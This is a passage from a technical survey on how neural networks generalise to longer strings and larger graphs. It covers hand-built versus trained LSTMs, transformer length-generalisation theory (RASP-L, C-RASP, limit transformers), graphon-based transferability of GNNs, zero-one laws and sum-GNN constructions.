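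The hand-built LSTM has three memory coordinates. One holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, and the other two hold a constant 1. Lan and colleagues set many of the weights to 127 or 254 so that the gates would be close enough to 1.

The task was to predict the next symbol, including the end-of-string symbol. The 950 training strings came from a random process that added each further pair of symbols with probability 0.7, and the largest $n$ among them was 21. The validation set contained one string for each $n$ from 22 to 71, and the test set contained one for each $n$ from 1 to 1,500. Accuracy was measured only on the predictable part of each string, from the first b onwards.

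Lan and colleagues trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the regularisation, the dropout rate (the share of the network randomly switched off during training) and the rule for early stopping. They selected the network with the lowest validation loss. It was correct up to $n = 72$ and had a test accuracy of 77.3 per cent. Starting at $n = 73$, it predicted the end of the string one b too early.

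The validation strings stopped at 71, so the selected network failed just beyond the range used to select it. The selection may therefore explain much of its success between 22 and 71.

The next table gives the lowest loss that Lan and colleagues found in the neighbourhood of each network, with a regularisation coefficient of 0.1 for L1 and L2.

| Objective | Near the hand-built LSTM | Near the best trained LSTM |
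|---|---|---|
| Prediction error (cross-entropy) | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction error + L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction error + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

L1 and L2 penalise the hand-built network heavily because its weights are large. Using weights as large as 127 exaggerates the difference, since in 32-bit arithmetic a gate's output already rounds to 1 at an input of about 18. With weights of about 18, the L1 loss would fall to roughly 40, still more than twice the loss near the trained network.

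The opposite happened with Bellman–Ford, where an L1 penalty helped networks find the right weights. A ReLU network can add two numbers exactly with weights of 1, but an LSTM needs large weights to bring its gates close enough to 0 or 1 to prevent leakage. So whether a penalty on large weights favours the correct solution depends on the architecture.

Without any penalty, the two networks have nearly the same loss. A network trained without early stopping reached a slightly lower loss, 0.357, but its test accuracy was only 65 per cent. Lan and colleagues take this as evidence that minimising prediction error alone leads to overfitting. But it does not show that the objective favours wrong counting. The number of a's in a string is random, so any network can lower its training loss by matching the accidental frequencies in the 950 strings. The hand-built LSTM could do this by adjusting its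 predictions for the a's and still count perfectly.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data using it. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and use more bits for larger numerators and denominators. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits and 401/1000 takes 41, while 127 takes only about 19. The hand-built network has the shorter description length of the two, and the shortest in the region around it that they examined.

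They examined only two random directions around each network, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot exclude a better optimum elsewhere. The other difficulty is that gradient descent cannot minimise description length, because the number of bits jumps when a weight changes slightly. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, had instead used an evolutionary search, which also chose the network's structure. It found small networks for $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$ and addition, and the researchers proved that these are correct on every input. Because the search method and the architecture changed along with the objective, the result does not show how much of the success was due to the objective.

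### Transformers and unseen positions

A transformer applies self-attention to all positions of a string. It usually receives positional encodings, since attention alone ignores order. In an early study, *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks (RNNs), using 20,910 models and 15 tasks. They trained on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500. The table shows the best run's percentage of correct output symbols on four of the tasks. Guessing would score 20 per cent on sorting and 50 per cent on the other three. The tape network is an RNN that can also read from and write to a memory tape.

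| Task | RNN | LSTM | Tape network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of b's even?) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Reverse a string | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | 50.3 | 57.6 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Sort symbols | 27.9 | 99.3 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Transformers did best on tasks where input order did not matter, such as sorting. Delétang and colleagues suspected that positional encodings caused the failures on longer inputs, because a network trained on 40 positions has never processed the encoding for position 150. When they plotted first-layer activations, those for strings of length 50 resembled those from training, while those for length 150 looked completely different. Positional encodings cannot be the whole explanation, since transformers also failed on parity, which does not depend on order, and the comparison included a version without positional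 encodings.

### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a rule for predicting which tasks transformers generalise on. The rule uses RASP-L, their variant of RASP, a programming language in which every program corresponds to a transformer. RASP-L excludes operations that are hard to learn. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not halve a position or add two positions.

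Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs is likely to generalise to longer ones if a simple RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it. They suggest that a possible mechanism is that training favours short programs.

The researchers tested four tasks that short programs can solve. Transformers trained to count from one number to another, with up to 50 numbers in the output, were almost perfect on outputs of 100 numbers. When all the training examples had the same length, they did not generalise at all. Transformers trained to copy strings of up to 40 symbols, with no symbol repeated, were perfect on strings of 50. They also generalised well on sorting and on finding the most frequent symbol. They failed to generalise on addition, parity and copying with repeated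 symbols, for which the researchers knew no short program. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs five symbols longer than the training range.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the format of the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them. For addition, they wrote the answer with the last digit first and labelled matching digits, which makes carrying easy. Most transformers trained on more than 40 digits added 50-digit numbers correctly, even with long chains of carries. For parity, they let the transformer write down a running result after each 1 in the input, and most runs generalised once the training strings were long enough. These results are stronger evidence for the conjecture than sorting known successes and failures, because the conjecture predicted the effect of each change.

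*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn just because a short program for it exists. A small transformer might find such a program by chance, but a large one with random starting weights mixes many computations together. The conjecture also lacked a complete definition of RASP-L, so nobody could prove that a task has no short program.

### A theorem for an idealised learner

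In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. They define a limit transformer, which uses one set of finite-precision weights for strings of every length. It may use position only through encodings that repeat with a fixed period and through attention to positions within a fixed distance. A target that such a transformer can express has a uniform solution in much the same sense as for graphs.

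For each $n$, the learner chooses a transformer $T_n$ that accepts up to $n$ symbols. This transformer must give the correct output on all strings of length up to $n/2$, and its complexity $\mathcal{R}$ must be nearly as low as possible:

$$\mathcal{R}(T_n) \le \frac{1}{n} + \inf_{T} \mathcal{R}(T),$$

where the infimum runs over all transformers of this kind that fit the same strings. The measure $\mathcal{R}$ adds up the number of layers and attention heads, the numerical precision, the sizes of the weights and the strength of attention between positions. If a limit transformer can express the target, then from some $n$ onwards every $T_n$ is correct up to length $n$, twice the training length.

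The proof works because a bound on $\mathcal{R}$ leaves only finitely many underlying algorithms. Every wrong algorithm fails on some string, so once the training strings are long enough to include such a string for each wrong algorithm, only correct algorithms remain. This also excludes the bad global minima that Yehudai and colleagues described.

The learner is very different from SGD. It sees the correct output for every string of length up to $n/2$, not just a sample, fits them all exactly, and finds almost the simplest transformer that does so. Standard training has no such regulariser. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary starting weights keep the positional part of $\mathcal{R}$ bounded in wide networks, so training may still have some of this bias, but they leave the dynamics of SGD to future work.

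To decide which tasks a limit transformer can express, they use C-RASP, a language that counts earlier positions with some property and compares the counts. Write $\#[\varphi]$ for the number of positions so far at which $\varphi$ holds. A C-RASP program for $a^nb^n$ is

$$\#[a] = \#[b] \;\wedge\; \#\big[\,a \wedge \#[b] \ge 1\,\big] = 0.$$

The second part says that no a comes after a b. Limit transformers can express every C-RASP program, including those that use position periodically and locally. No such program computes parity. Limit transformers cannot copy arbitrary strings, because copying requires about $N$ bits to pass from the first half of a string of length $2N$ to the second, and only about $\log N$ bits can. Rosenbluth's bound on sum GNNs likewise limits each node to about $\log n$ bits.

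Huang and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 simple formal languages, using lengths up to 50, and tested them on lengths up to 150. The transformers generalised on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. However, Huang and colleagues chose the training settings by performance on lengths up to about 100, so only the results from 101 to 150 are independent of that choice. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same division across random seeds, with training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500.

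This division depends on whether the transformer's use of position extends to every length, not on ordinary expressivity. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that transformers can in principle express all the tasks in a similar set, but that length generalisation still varies with whether a task is in C-RASP.

### How long the training strings must be

The theorem guarantees that some training length is sufficient but does not give a number. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) gave the first bounds on this length for limit transformers in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*. They show that if two one-layer transformers nearly agree on all strings up to some length $N$, they nearly agree on all strings, because a short string can stand in for a long one with roughly the same proportions of symbols. Wittig and colleagues' finite covers for mean GNNs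 use the same property.

Up to a constant factor, the length $N$ need be no more than the larger of two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma} \qquad \text{and} \qquad |\Sigma|^6\, \Delta^7 \left(\frac{\tau L}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $p$ is the precision in bits, $\gamma$ the smallest gap between attention scores, $L$ a measure of the size of the weights, $\Delta$ the period of the positional encodings, $|\Sigma|$ the number of different symbols, $\tau$ the reach of local attention and $\varepsilon$ the allowed error. With $p = 8$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the first term alone is 65,536. Transformers often generalise from far shorter strings, so the bound is more useful for showing what makes a task harder than for choosing a training length.

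Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on how long strings must be to distinguish any two different C-RASP programs of a given size, even if the programs nest their counts only two deep. Such a program can check whether the numbers of various symbols in a string solve a polynomial equation. If a computable bound existed, one could decide whether any such equation has a solution in whole numbers by running the program on all strings up to the bound, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this.

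The result holds for any learner, including SGD, because no method can tell apart two programs that agree on all its training data, but it concerns the worst case. For transformers with fixed finite precision throughout, Yang and colleagues prove that strings of length exponential in the size of the program are enough to distinguish it from others, and that some programs require strings this long.

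The C-RASP rule predicts that transformers will generalise when recognising strings with an even number of a's and at most $k$ of them, because for any fixed $k$ a C-RASP program can list the allowed counts (0, 2, 4 and so on). But transformers fail on this task even at $k = 50$. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, explain the failure by the size of the program. For two classes of C-RASP programs, they prove that the number of training strings needed grows at most exponentially with program size. The parity program has a case for every even number up to $k$, so the bound is exponential in $k$. A program that only checks whether there are more than $k$ a's needs little more than the digits of $k$, so the bound is polynomial in $k$, and transformers generalise almost perfectly on that task.

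This makes the rule more precise, but it does not fully resolve the contradiction, although Zetzsche and colleagues say it does. Their bound is an upper limit, so it is consistent with bounded parity needing a huge sample but does not prove it. The explanation still fits an earlier result on graphs, where a sum GNN could copy $c$ from the leaves of a star with one term for each value of $c$ up to 100, but training did not find that solution either. Solutions that work by listing cases seem to be hard to learn, even when a network can express them.

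According to *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026), the length of the training strings determines which behaviours appear in the data, and the number of samples determines how reliably a transformer learns them. For a fixed total number of symbols, a few long strings can therefore be better than many short ones. The paper confirmed this on one formal language, using test strings five times as long as the training strings.

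### Looped transformers

Parity is hard for an ordinary transformer partly because the natural method updates a running result once per symbol, and the transformer has a fixed number of layers. A looped transformer applies the same layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps on longer inputs, much like the iterative GNNs of Tang and colleagues. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) shows that repeated RASP-L programs solve parity, addition and copying. It reports that a looped network trained on final answers, with a number of steps that depends on the input, generalises to longer inputs better than the baselines.

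Researchers disagree more about why looping helps than about whether it does. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) attributes the advantage to easier optimisation, which guides training towards solutions that generalise. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) points out that looped transformers also fail at extreme numbers of steps, and asks whether successful extrapolation implies that the network carries out the intended iteration.

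### What carries over to graphs

A string is a path graph with labelled nodes. Its inner nodes have two neighbours at any length, so with a fixed alphabet, short strings already contain every possible local pattern of a given depth. The LSTM failed above $n = 256$ because its counter was slightly wrong at every step and the error grew with the count, not because longer strings contained new local patterns. Errors can also accumulate in graphs, either in a sum readout, where a small error per node adds up over all nodes, or in a recurrent GNN that runs for many rounds.

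Unfamiliar positions are mostly a problem for sequence models. An ordinary GNN has no positional encodings, so a larger graph can't introduce ones it wasn't trained on, and remedies such as labelling matching digits have no direct equivalent. Graph transformers are an exception, because their encodings can change with the size of the graph.

The corresponding problem for graphs is changing degrees. In a transformer, the number of positions that each position attends to also grows with length, but attention takes an average, so the result stays in the same range. A sum over neighbours can leave that range as the degree grows. However, averaging gives a single important symbol less influence in a longer string, just as it gives one marked leaf less influence in a mean GNN when there are more leaves. Huang and colleagues counteract this by multiplying attention scores by the logarithm of the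 string's length, which lets attention stay concentrated on a few symbols. A mean GNN cannot use this correction because it gives every neighbour the same weight.

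## Whether small graphs determine the right answer on large graphs

Suppose every training graph has 20 nodes. A network with a sum readout and one with a mean readout can then compute the same function on these graphs, because the sum is 20 times the mean and the final MLP can absorb the factor. But on a graph made of two copies of a training graph, the sum doubles and the mean stays the same. Either behaviour can be right, since two copies of a molecule contain twice as many atoms as one but the same share of carbon. The training data contain no information about which behaviour the task requires, so a network cannot learn it from them, whatever its architecture or optimiser.

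Something else has to link small graphs to large ones. The finite-cover theorem used a distance between graphs and a limit on how fast the network's output may change. A related approach is to specify which large graphs are equivalent to a given small one, and then study what happens as graphs grow without bound.

### Inputs that grow towards a limit

Levin, Ma and colleagues (2025) generalise this approach in *On Transferring Transferability*. They start with a rule that turns a small input into an equivalent larger one. For sets of numbers, one such rule duplicates every element and another adds zeros.

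| Set | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-3, -1$ | $-4$ | $-2$ | $-1$ |
| duplicated: $-3, -3, -1, -1$ | $-8$ | $-2$ | $-1$ |
| with added zeros: $-3, -1, 0, 0$ | $-4$ | $-1$ | $0$ |

Let $V_n$ be the space of inputs of size $n$, and let $\varphi_{N,n}$ be the rule that enlarges an input from size $n$ to size $N$. Functions $f_n$ with one number as output are compatible with the rule if they ignore the order of the elements and

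$$f_N(\varphi_{N,n}(x)) = f_n(x)$$

for every $x$ and every size $N$ to which the rule can enlarge it. In the table, the mean and the maximum are compatible with duplication, and the sum is compatible with added zeros.

If we treat every input as identical to its enlarged versions, inputs of all sizes lie in one space. To measure the distance between two inputs of different sizes, we enlarge both to a common size and reorder their nodes to make the distance as small as possible. We then complete the space by adding the limits of Cauchy sequences. Levin and colleagues call a network transferable if a single continuous function $f_\infty$ on the completed space agrees with $f_n$, the function the network computes on inputs of size $n$, for every $n$.

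Their main theorem says that if inputs $x_n$ of growing size converge to a limit, the difference between $f_n(x_n)$ and $f_m(x_m)$ tends to zero as $n$ and $m$ grow. If $f_\infty$ also has a Lipschitz constant $L$, then for any two sizes

$$|f_n(x_n) - f_m(x_m)| \le L\, d(x_n, x_m).$$

The proof is short, because both outputs are values of the same continuous function at two nearby points.

For graphs, duplication replaces each node with several copies, and two copies share an edge whenever their originals did. Doubling a triangle this way gives a graph with 6 nodes, 12 edges and 8 triangles. Every degree rises from 2 to 4, but the degree divided by the number of nodes stays at 2/3.

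The limits of growing graphs under this rule are graphons. A graph can be drawn as a square table of possible edges, with a black cell for every edge and a white cell for every missing one. As the graph grows, the cells shrink and the pattern can blur into shades of grey. A graphon is a function $W(x,y)$ with values between 0 and 1 that gives the shade at each point. For instance, random graphs with edge probability 0.3 converge to the constant graphon 0.3. The usual distance, the cut distance, compares how densely edges connect any two groups of nodes.

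A plain sum over neighbours is not compatible with duplication, because it doubles when the number of neighbours doubles. The extension of message passing to graphons in the *Survey on Generalization Theory for Graph Neural Networks* therefore divides each sum by the number of nodes in the graph.

Compatibility alone does not make a network transferable. Levin and colleagues ran untrained networks on two sequences of graphs with the same limit, the constant graphon 1/2. In the first sequence, every pair of nodes shared an edge of weight 1/2. In the second, each pair had probability 1/2 of sharing an edge of weight 1.

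An invariant graph network (IGN) alternates linear layers on the whole adjacency matrix with simple nonlinearities. Its output changed with graph size even on the first sequence. A modified version with compatible layers gave a constant output on the first sequence, but its output on the second did not approach that value. When Levin and colleagues also restricted the layers to continuous ones, producing what they call a continuous GGNN (generalizable graph neural network), the outputs on both sequences converged to the same value.

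The average squared edge weight is compatible but not continuous. Duplication leaves it unchanged, but it is 1/4 on the first sequence and close to 1/2 on the second.

### What the task has to satisfy

Transferability is a property of the network, and a transferable network can converge to the wrong answer. For accuracy on large inputs, the target also has to be continuous on the same limit space. Levin and colleagues tested this with two tasks on sets of points. On sets larger than those in training, mean aggregation did best when the target was a statistical property of the distribution the points came from, and maximum aggregation did best when the target was the greatest distance of any point from the origin.

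They also prove a bound on the gap between the loss on $N$ training inputs of size $n$ and the expected loss in the limit. One part of the bound shrinks as $N$ grows. Another part is proportional to the distance between the distribution of size-$n$ inputs and the distribution of their limits, and it shrinks only with larger training inputs. The bound also grows with the Lipschitz constant of the trained network, which ordinary training does not control.

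Counting is the first of two important cases that fall outside this theory. Duplication doubles the number of nodes, so the count is not compatible with it. Adding zeros keeps a sum of ones unchanged, but a set of 50 ones and a set of 1,000 ones are then 950 apart, and sets of ones do not converge as they grow. The theorem allows the outputs on those two sets to differ by as much as $950L$, which rules out very little.

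The other case is sparse graphs, where the share of node pairs with an edge goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the average degree stays at 5, this share is about $5/n$. All such graphs converge to the same graphon as graphs without edges. If a network is continuous in the cut distance, its output on them therefore approaches its output on graphs without edges, even if the right answer depends on the edges.

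### Networks whose output becomes constant

Convergence can also be too strong. If nearly all large graphs of some kind approach the same limit, a continuous network gives nearly the same output on all of them, even when their labels differ.

Adam-Day, Benedikt and colleagues (2024), in *Almost Surely Asymptotically Constant Graph Neural Networks*, proved that this happens on several standard kinds of random graph. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and any probability $\theta > 0$, once the graphs are large enough, the network's output lies within $\varepsilon$ of a fixed value with probability at least $1 - \theta$. The theorem covers mean GNNs, graph attention networks, and GPS with mean aggregation and random-walk encodings. It requires that

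- the features of different nodes are independent of each other and of the edges, and come from one bounded distribution;
- every aggregation, including the readout, is a mean or a weighted mean;
- all other functions in the network are Lipschitz on bounded ranges;
- the graphs come from a preferential-attachment model, from a block model with fixed edge probabilities and stable community proportions, or from $G(n,p)$ with $p$ roughly constant or falling at one of several regular rates, down to $K/n$.

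Averaging explains the result. If features are uniform between 0 and 1, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.13 over 5 neighbours and 0.013 over 500. All nodes in a dense graph therefore receive almost the same message, and the output for most of them depends only on their own features. In sparse graphs, neighbourhoods stay small and varied, but the share of nodes with each kind of neighbourhood converges as the graph grows, so an average over all nodes converges too.

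In experiments with untrained networks on graphs of up to 10,000 nodes, each network's final output was the same for $p = 0.1$ as for $p = \log(n)/n$, although at 10,000 nodes the graphs with $p = 0.1$ have about a hundred times as many edges. The networks also converged on real planar graphs from a geographic dataset, but more slowly.

The graphs have to grow in a regular way. Adam-Day and colleagues give the example of random graphs in which $p$ is $1/2$ for even $n$ and $1/n$ for odd $n$. The share of isolated nodes, which a mean GNN can compute, then keeps alternating between about 0 and 37 per cent as $n$ grows. No collection of small graphs would help a network predict the next value without seeing the graph's edges, but the GNN remains correct at every size.

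In an earlier paper, *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks*, Adam-Day, Iliant and Ceylan (2023) proved that the probability that a yes/no classifier outputs "yes" on a graph from $G(n,p)$, with $p$ fixed, tends to either 0 or 1 as the graphs grow. For graph convolutional networks, the theorem assumes independent features without heavy tails, a Lipschitz activation function and a mean readout. For sum GNNs, the activation function must level off in both directions, as clip does, and the readout must be a mean or a maximum. Both versions exclude a few borderline weight settings but hold for all other weights, however the network was trained.

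These networks therefore cannot decide whether a graph has an even number of nodes. Neither theorem applies to networks with ReLU and a sum readout, since their values can grow with the graph. In the experiments, the convolutional networks reached their final answer at around 1,000 nodes, while sum GNNs reached theirs only on larger graphs.

The zero-one law is compatible with uniform expressivity. A sum GNN with a virtual node can decide at every size whether a graph contains a red node with a blue neighbour. But in a random graph of 50 nodes with random colours and $p = 1/2$, the answer is almost always yes, so a network that always outputs "yes" would classify almost every such graph correctly. High accuracy on large random graphs is therefore weak evidence of size generalisation unless the correct answers still vary at that size.

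### When the label is the source of the graph

Convergence is helpful if the task is to identify the process that generated a graph. *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* studies this case with eight graphons, where the label of a graph says which graphon it came from. For two graphs from possibly different graphons, the paper bounds the difference between a network's outputs by a constant times

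$$\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_{\text{gra}} + \varepsilon_2.$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ measure how far each graph is from its own graphon, and shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The middle term measures how far apart the two graphons are, and larger graphs do not reduce it.

The training sets contained 100,000 nodes in total, divided between graphs of 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 nodes. The researchers gradually allocated more of these nodes to large graphs and fewer to small ones, and tested on graphs of the same four sizes and on graphs of 2,048 nodes.

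This is the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the test error fell and then rose. Error at 2,048 nodes quickly fell to almost zero, but the overall error rose because the training sets no longer contained enough small graphs, which increased error on the four training sizes. A graph of 1,024 nodes also uses as much of the budget as eight graphs of 128, so training sets with larger graphs contained fewer graphs in total. The same pattern appeared with GIN and with a network that processed only the nodes' positional encodings.

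When the researchers instead altered the graphons behind half of the test graphs, error hardly changed on the unaltered half but rose sharply on the altered half. Changing the source of the graphs therefore increased error far more than doubling their size did. However, the graphs were unusually clean, because their edge weights were the exact values of the graphon rather than edges randomly present or absent.

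Positional encodings can also disturb transfer. The encodings here were the first $k$ eigenvectors of a matrix describing the graph. When two eigenvalues are close, a small change in the graph can change their eigenvectors greatly. The constant in the bound therefore grows with $k$ and with the inverse of the smallest gap between eigenvalues. In the experiments, a moderate $k$ worked best, and larger values did the most damage at 2,048 nodes.

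The results on real data were less clear. Adding 1 per cent of larger synthetic graphs to the training set reduced the test error from 43.8 to 40.7 per cent on COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, but raised it from 41.1 to 43.7 per cent on Reddit discussion threads.

### Communities, triangles and hubs

In *GraphUniverse*, each community has the same typical features, degrees and connections to other communities in every graph, and the range of average degrees does not depend on graph size. Labelling nodes by community is therefore almost the same task at 700 nodes as at 200, which fits the drop of only about 2 per cent. GPS and neural sheaf diffusion lost slightly more than the other networks, which the paper attributes to their global parts.

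Changes in other graph properties could matter more than changes in size. For example, GIN was highly sensitive to shifts in average degree when it had trained on graphs with few edges. The effect of a shift also depended on the training graphs, so a stronger tendency of nodes to connect within their community could help one network and harm another.

GIN fails to count triangles on larger graphs at least partly for a different reason. No ordinary GNN can count triangles in general, because it cannot tell two separate triangles from a hexagon. As with the cycles in biological graphs, GIN has to rely on properties that correlate with triangles in the training graphs, such as degrees and communities. GPS also receives positional encodings, some of which reveal triangles directly. Encodings based on random walks can do this because a walk can return to its starting node after exactly three steps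 only by going around a triangle.

Levin and colleagues ran a related test in which networks had to compute a weighted triangle density for each node. The continuous GGNN did best on large graphs. A message-passing network did poorly even though it is transferable, which they attribute to its inability to detect triangles.

That explanation is doubtful for these particular graphs. All edge weights and node features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The target for node $i$ was

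$$y_i = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j,k} A_{ij}A_{jk}A_{ki}\,x_i x_j x_k.$$

When $n$ is large, averaging over three edge weights and two features gives $y_i \approx x_i/32$. A network can therefore approximate $y_i$ from the node's own feature, without detecting any triangles. Adam-Day and colleagues describe the same effect, which makes large random graphs a poor test of whether a network can count triangles.

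In the neural ODE experiments of Laber and colleagues, how uneven the degrees were had the clearest effect on generalisation. When degrees were moderately uneven, at $\gamma = 3.0$, the networks still generalised for the models of epidemics and chemical reactions but not for the other three systems. Clustering, the tendency of a node's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, played a secondary role.

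The findings also held for other measures of error, so they do not arise just because larger values produce larger additive errors. The failures could look plausible because the networks still settled into stable states on larger graphs, but these could differ from the stable states of the true system.

### Expressivity and the distance to the training graphs

If patterns that are missing from the training data cause failures, a more expressive network might do worse, because it can react to more differences between training and test graphs. Maskey, Paolino and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *Graph Representational Learning*. They measure the distance between graphs by comparing the tree-shaped neighbourhoods of their nodes, and refine this distance for networks that also receive counts of small subgraphs such as cycles. They define $\xi$ as the largest distance from any test graph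 to its nearest training graph.

Their bound on the test error is the sum of the training error, a term for the network's complexity relative to the number of training graphs, and a term proportional to $\xi$. It assumes that graphs close to each other tend to have the same label. A more expressive network requires a finer distance, under which $\xi$ is at least as large. Extra expressivity can therefore worsen the bound unless it captures something the labels depend on.

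In one experiment, networks were trained to classify random graphs by whether they had more cycles of length 3 and 4 than the median graph. The table lists the networks from least to most expressive. All classified more than 99 per cent of the training graphs correctly.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Message passing | 84.9% |
| with counts of 3-cycles | 86.6% |
| with counts of cycles up to length 4 | 97.9% |
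| with counts of cycles up to length 7 | 96.6% |
| Subgraph GNN | 86.2% |
| Local 2-GNN | 85.4% |
| Local folklore 2-GNN | 84.5% |

The most expressive network did no better than plain message passing. But the best network received the relevant cycle counts as input, while the last three had to learn to compute them. Algorithmic alignment would predict the same ranking, so the experiment does not isolate any harm from expressivity. It also included no tests on larger graphs.

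The theory also provides little information about much larger graphs. It covers networks with a sum readout, including one that counts nodes. The bound on that network's output holds only if the distance between two graphs grows at least in proportion to the difference in their numbers of nodes. With a fixed training set, $\xi$ therefore increases without limit as the test graphs grow, and the bound soon exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate. Maskey and colleagues describe their bounds as qualitative guidelines and report values around $10^4$, compared with about $10^{16}$ for an earlier method.

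### Which failures vanish when local structure stays fixed

For some tasks, small graphs determine the right answer. Suppose that a node's correct label depends only on its $d$-pattern, and that every $d$-pattern in the large graphs also occurs in training. A $d$-layer GNN gives the same output to all nodes with the same $d$-pattern, so if it labels every training node correctly, it also labels every node in the large graphs correctly, whichever global minimum training found.

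Real patterns rarely repeat exactly, so networks must also treat similar patterns alike, and they seem to do this well. The student networks of Yehudai and colleagues kept a low error when the expected degree stayed constant, and the results on community detection and on neural ODEs for graphs with fairly even degrees are consistent with this. In these cases, the failures reported on larger graphs mostly disappear when the local structure stays the same, which suggests that the data is their main cause.

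The exception is graphs with very uneven degrees, where the nodes with the most neighbours have patterns that small graphs lack, even if the average degree stays constant. These nodes make up a shrinking share of the graph as it grows, so they hardly affect a mean over all nodes, but a prediction for one of them can still be badly wrong.

A fixed local structure does not help if the answer depends on something outside the $d$-patterns, such as the distance to a node more than $d$ steps away or the number of triangles.

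Answers for whole graphs raise a further problem because the readout can depend on the number of nodes. If the proportions of all patterns stay the same, a mean readout gives the final MLP the same input at every size, but with a sum readout that input grows with $n$. This is how the node-counting network could fail beyond 50 nodes even if the larger graphs contain no new patterns.

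## Whether training can reach the networks that the proofs construct

Even where small graphs determine the right answer, training still has to find weights that produce it. An expressivity proof supplies one such setting of the weights. Some settings consist of a few small whole numbers, while others work only if the network stores hundreds of digits without error, which makes it very unlikely that gradient descent will find them.

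### Logical queries and averages

GC2 queries have the simplest constructions. In *Is uniform expressivity too restrictive?*, Khalife and Tonelli-Cueto measure a query by its depth $q$, which counts the colours and logical steps in the formula. A sum GNN with clip activation needs $q$ layers of size at most $4q$. All layers can share weights, the biases can be whole numbers, and the other weights can be $-1$, 0 or 1.

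However, unneeded weights have to be exactly zero, as in the network that combines sum and mean. Suppose the coordinate that detects blue neighbours has a leftover weight of 0.001 on the number of red neighbours. This does little harm in training graphs with at most 50 neighbours per node, but it sets the coordinate to 1 at a node with 1,000 red neighbours and no blue ones.

A sum GNN that imitates mean aggregation has to be larger. It cannot divide the sum of the neighbours' values by their number $n$, but it can test whether the mean is below a threshold $s$, because that is the same as testing whether the sum is below $sn$. Rosenbluth uses this to build a detector for each short interval between 0 and 1. For the interval from $s - \delta$ to $s$, the detector is

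$$\text{clip}(z) - \text{clip}(z - n), \qquad z = \frac{sn - \text{sum}}{\delta}.$$

Apart from a narrow margin at each end, this is 1 when the mean lies in the interval and 0 otherwise.

To imitate one layer with $d$ features to within $\varepsilon$, the network needs a size of order $d/\varepsilon$. With more layers, the errors of early layers grow as they pass through later ones, so the early layers must be more accurate. For a mean GNN $N_M$ with $m$ layers and largest Lipschitz constant $a$, Rosenbluth and colleagues bound the size of the sum GNN by

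$$O\left(|N_M| + \frac{d\,m\,ad\,\big((2ad)^m - 1\big)}{\varepsilon\,(2ad - 1)}\right).$$

With $d = 16$, $a = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the fraction is about 26,000 for one layer, 1.7 million for two and 81 million for three. Rosenbluth and colleagues do not know whether another construction would make it much smaller.

The detectors are also sensitive to small errors in the weights if the network computes $\text{clip}(z)$ as $\max(0, z) - \max(0, z-1)$, because this subtracts one large number from another when $z$ is large. Suppose $\delta = 0.01$ and the mean is 0.5 below $s$, so that $z = 50n$. An error of one part in 100,000 in the weight of one ReLU unit then changes the detector's output by 0.01 at a node with 20 neighbours, but by 0.5 at a node with 1,000. The formula with which a sum GNN can copy $c$ from the leaves of a star is sensitive in the same way, which may be one reason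 why the trained networks failed at larger $k$.

This fragility comes from the way the network computes clip. With one more layer in the MLP, it can compute

$$\text{clip}(z) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - \max(0, z)).$$

Here the outer ReLU outputs exactly 0 for every large $z$. A slightly wrong weight on $z$ moves the edge of the interval a little, but the resulting error no longer grows with $n$. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore differ greatly in how precisely training must set their weights.

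### A Turing machine in the digits of a number

Rosenbluth and Grohe proved the most general positive result. Their recurrent GNNs repeat a single layer, with sum aggregation and ReLU, as often as necessary. These networks can compute every computable function of a node that gives equal values to nodes with the same colour under colour refinement in graphs of the same size. For each such function, one set of weights computes the exact value on all graphs.

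Each node must receive the number of nodes $n$ as part of its input, because without it no message-passing algorithm can decide whether a node lies on a cycle. If the graph is a cycle, all nodes receive the same messages regardless of the cycle's length, so the algorithm always stops after the same number of rounds. The middle node of a long enough path receives the same messages during those rounds, so the algorithm wrongly answers that this node lies on a cycle.

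In the construction, each node first assembles a complete description of its colour and then emulates a Turing machine that computes the answer from it. A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, but a node has a fixed number of coordinates. The network therefore stores a string of bits $b_1, b_2, \dots$ in the digits of a single number,

$$x = \sum_i \frac{2b_i + 1}{4^i},$$

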